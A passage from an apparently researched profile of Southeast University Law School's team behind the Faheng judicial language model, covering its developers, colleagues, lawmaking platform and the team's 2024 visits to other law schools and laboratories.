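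Southeast University Law School reported that by 16 May 2025 the team had its upgraded judicial version, Faheng-R1E, and that Wang was promising a larger model, Faheng-M1, with 235 billion parameters. The largest of the open Qwen3 models, which Alibaba had released a few weeks earlier, is the same size, so the team probably meant to adapt that model rather than train its own from scratch. It is unconfirmed whether M1 was released.

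Running Faheng on a court's own computers would address Zheng's concern about companies holding case data, but it would not make a tired judge less inclined to accept a suggested answer. If a court came to depend on Faheng, the law school would be in much the same position as the suppliers Zheng wants to restrain.

Wang presents Faheng to visitors and describes plans for its future, but its main developer is Bi Sheng, according to Southeast University Law School's *The School of Law, Southeast University Held a Thematic Salon* (2025). This suggests that Wang directs the project and Bi leads its engineering. At the salon on 5 March, Bi showed colleagues how to give the model a role and break a task into smaller ones. Another colleague, Chang Tengyuan, warned researchers not to rely on such tools at the expense of their own abilities.

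### Colleagues and visits in 2024

Bi is one of a fairly stable group around Wang. Xu Minchuan, an associate professor and assistant to the dean, often chairs its meetings. Yang Jie, who has studied drunk-driving cases, is deputy director of the university's laboratory for law and digital technology. Feng Yuqing, who works on software that analyses cases, is secretary general of the Jiangsu digital law society, and Miao Zeyi and Wang Yuan are its deputy secretaries general. Yu Tao, Bi Wenxuan and postdoctoral researcher Gong Shanyao joined some of the visits in 2024. The name spellings come from the school's English notices, and the Chinese characters are unconfirmed.

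The group also works on lawmaking. In May 2025, Xu told visitors from Nanjing University that the school's lawmaking platform could help at every stage they had asked about, from drafting to sorting public comments, except evaluating a law after it takes effect. Southeast University Law School has also led a second national project, on analysing public opinion about legislation and reviewing legal provisions by computer. The school says the project passed its mid-term assessment, but the project's leader is unconfirmed.

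In the summer and autumn of 2024, Wang took the team to see how others had organised similar work. At the Shanghai Law Society on 10 July, he proposed that the law societies of the Yangtze River Delta lead the region's universities in writing model programmes for training digital law students. Shi Weidong, the society's vice president, supported the idea and wanted a programme suitable for use worldwide. Southeast University Law School reported that the two sides also discussed a language model for foreign-related law and guidelines for governing humanoid robots.

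The regional version was the more useful proposal. Digital law students need some computing as well as law, and few law schools can teach both well alone, so it makes sense for them to share courses and teachers. It is unconfirmed whether the universities adopted a common programme.

The next day the team visited Zhejiang University's Digital Rule of Law Laboratory, where Wu Yiquan explained the design, data and evaluation of Zhihai-Luwen. The visit was well timed for comparing methods, since Faheng's release was four months away, but what the team learned from it is unconfirmed. The hosts also explained how they ran the laboratory and recruited students. According to Southeast University Law School, Wang's team made setting up its own digital law laboratory its next priority.

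On 21 September the team visited Southwest University of Political Science and Law, which has a Ministry of Education engineering centre for intelligent justice. The centre's staff demonstrated a service platform for lawsuits and petitions, a model that gives warnings about people with mental disorders, and a system that reads emotions from faces. According to Southeast University Law School, Wang praised the centre's distinctive research. The warning model and the emotion-reading system carry much greater risks than a robot that answers legal questions, because a false reading could bring an innocent person under suspicion. Wang's view of these two systems is unconfirmed.

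The team also held a seminar for young digital law teachers at East China University of Political Science and Law, according to Southeast University Law School. By late November Southeast University had its own Future Rule of Law and Digital Intelligence Technology Innovation Laboratory, which helped organise the Nantong meeting where Faheng first appeared.
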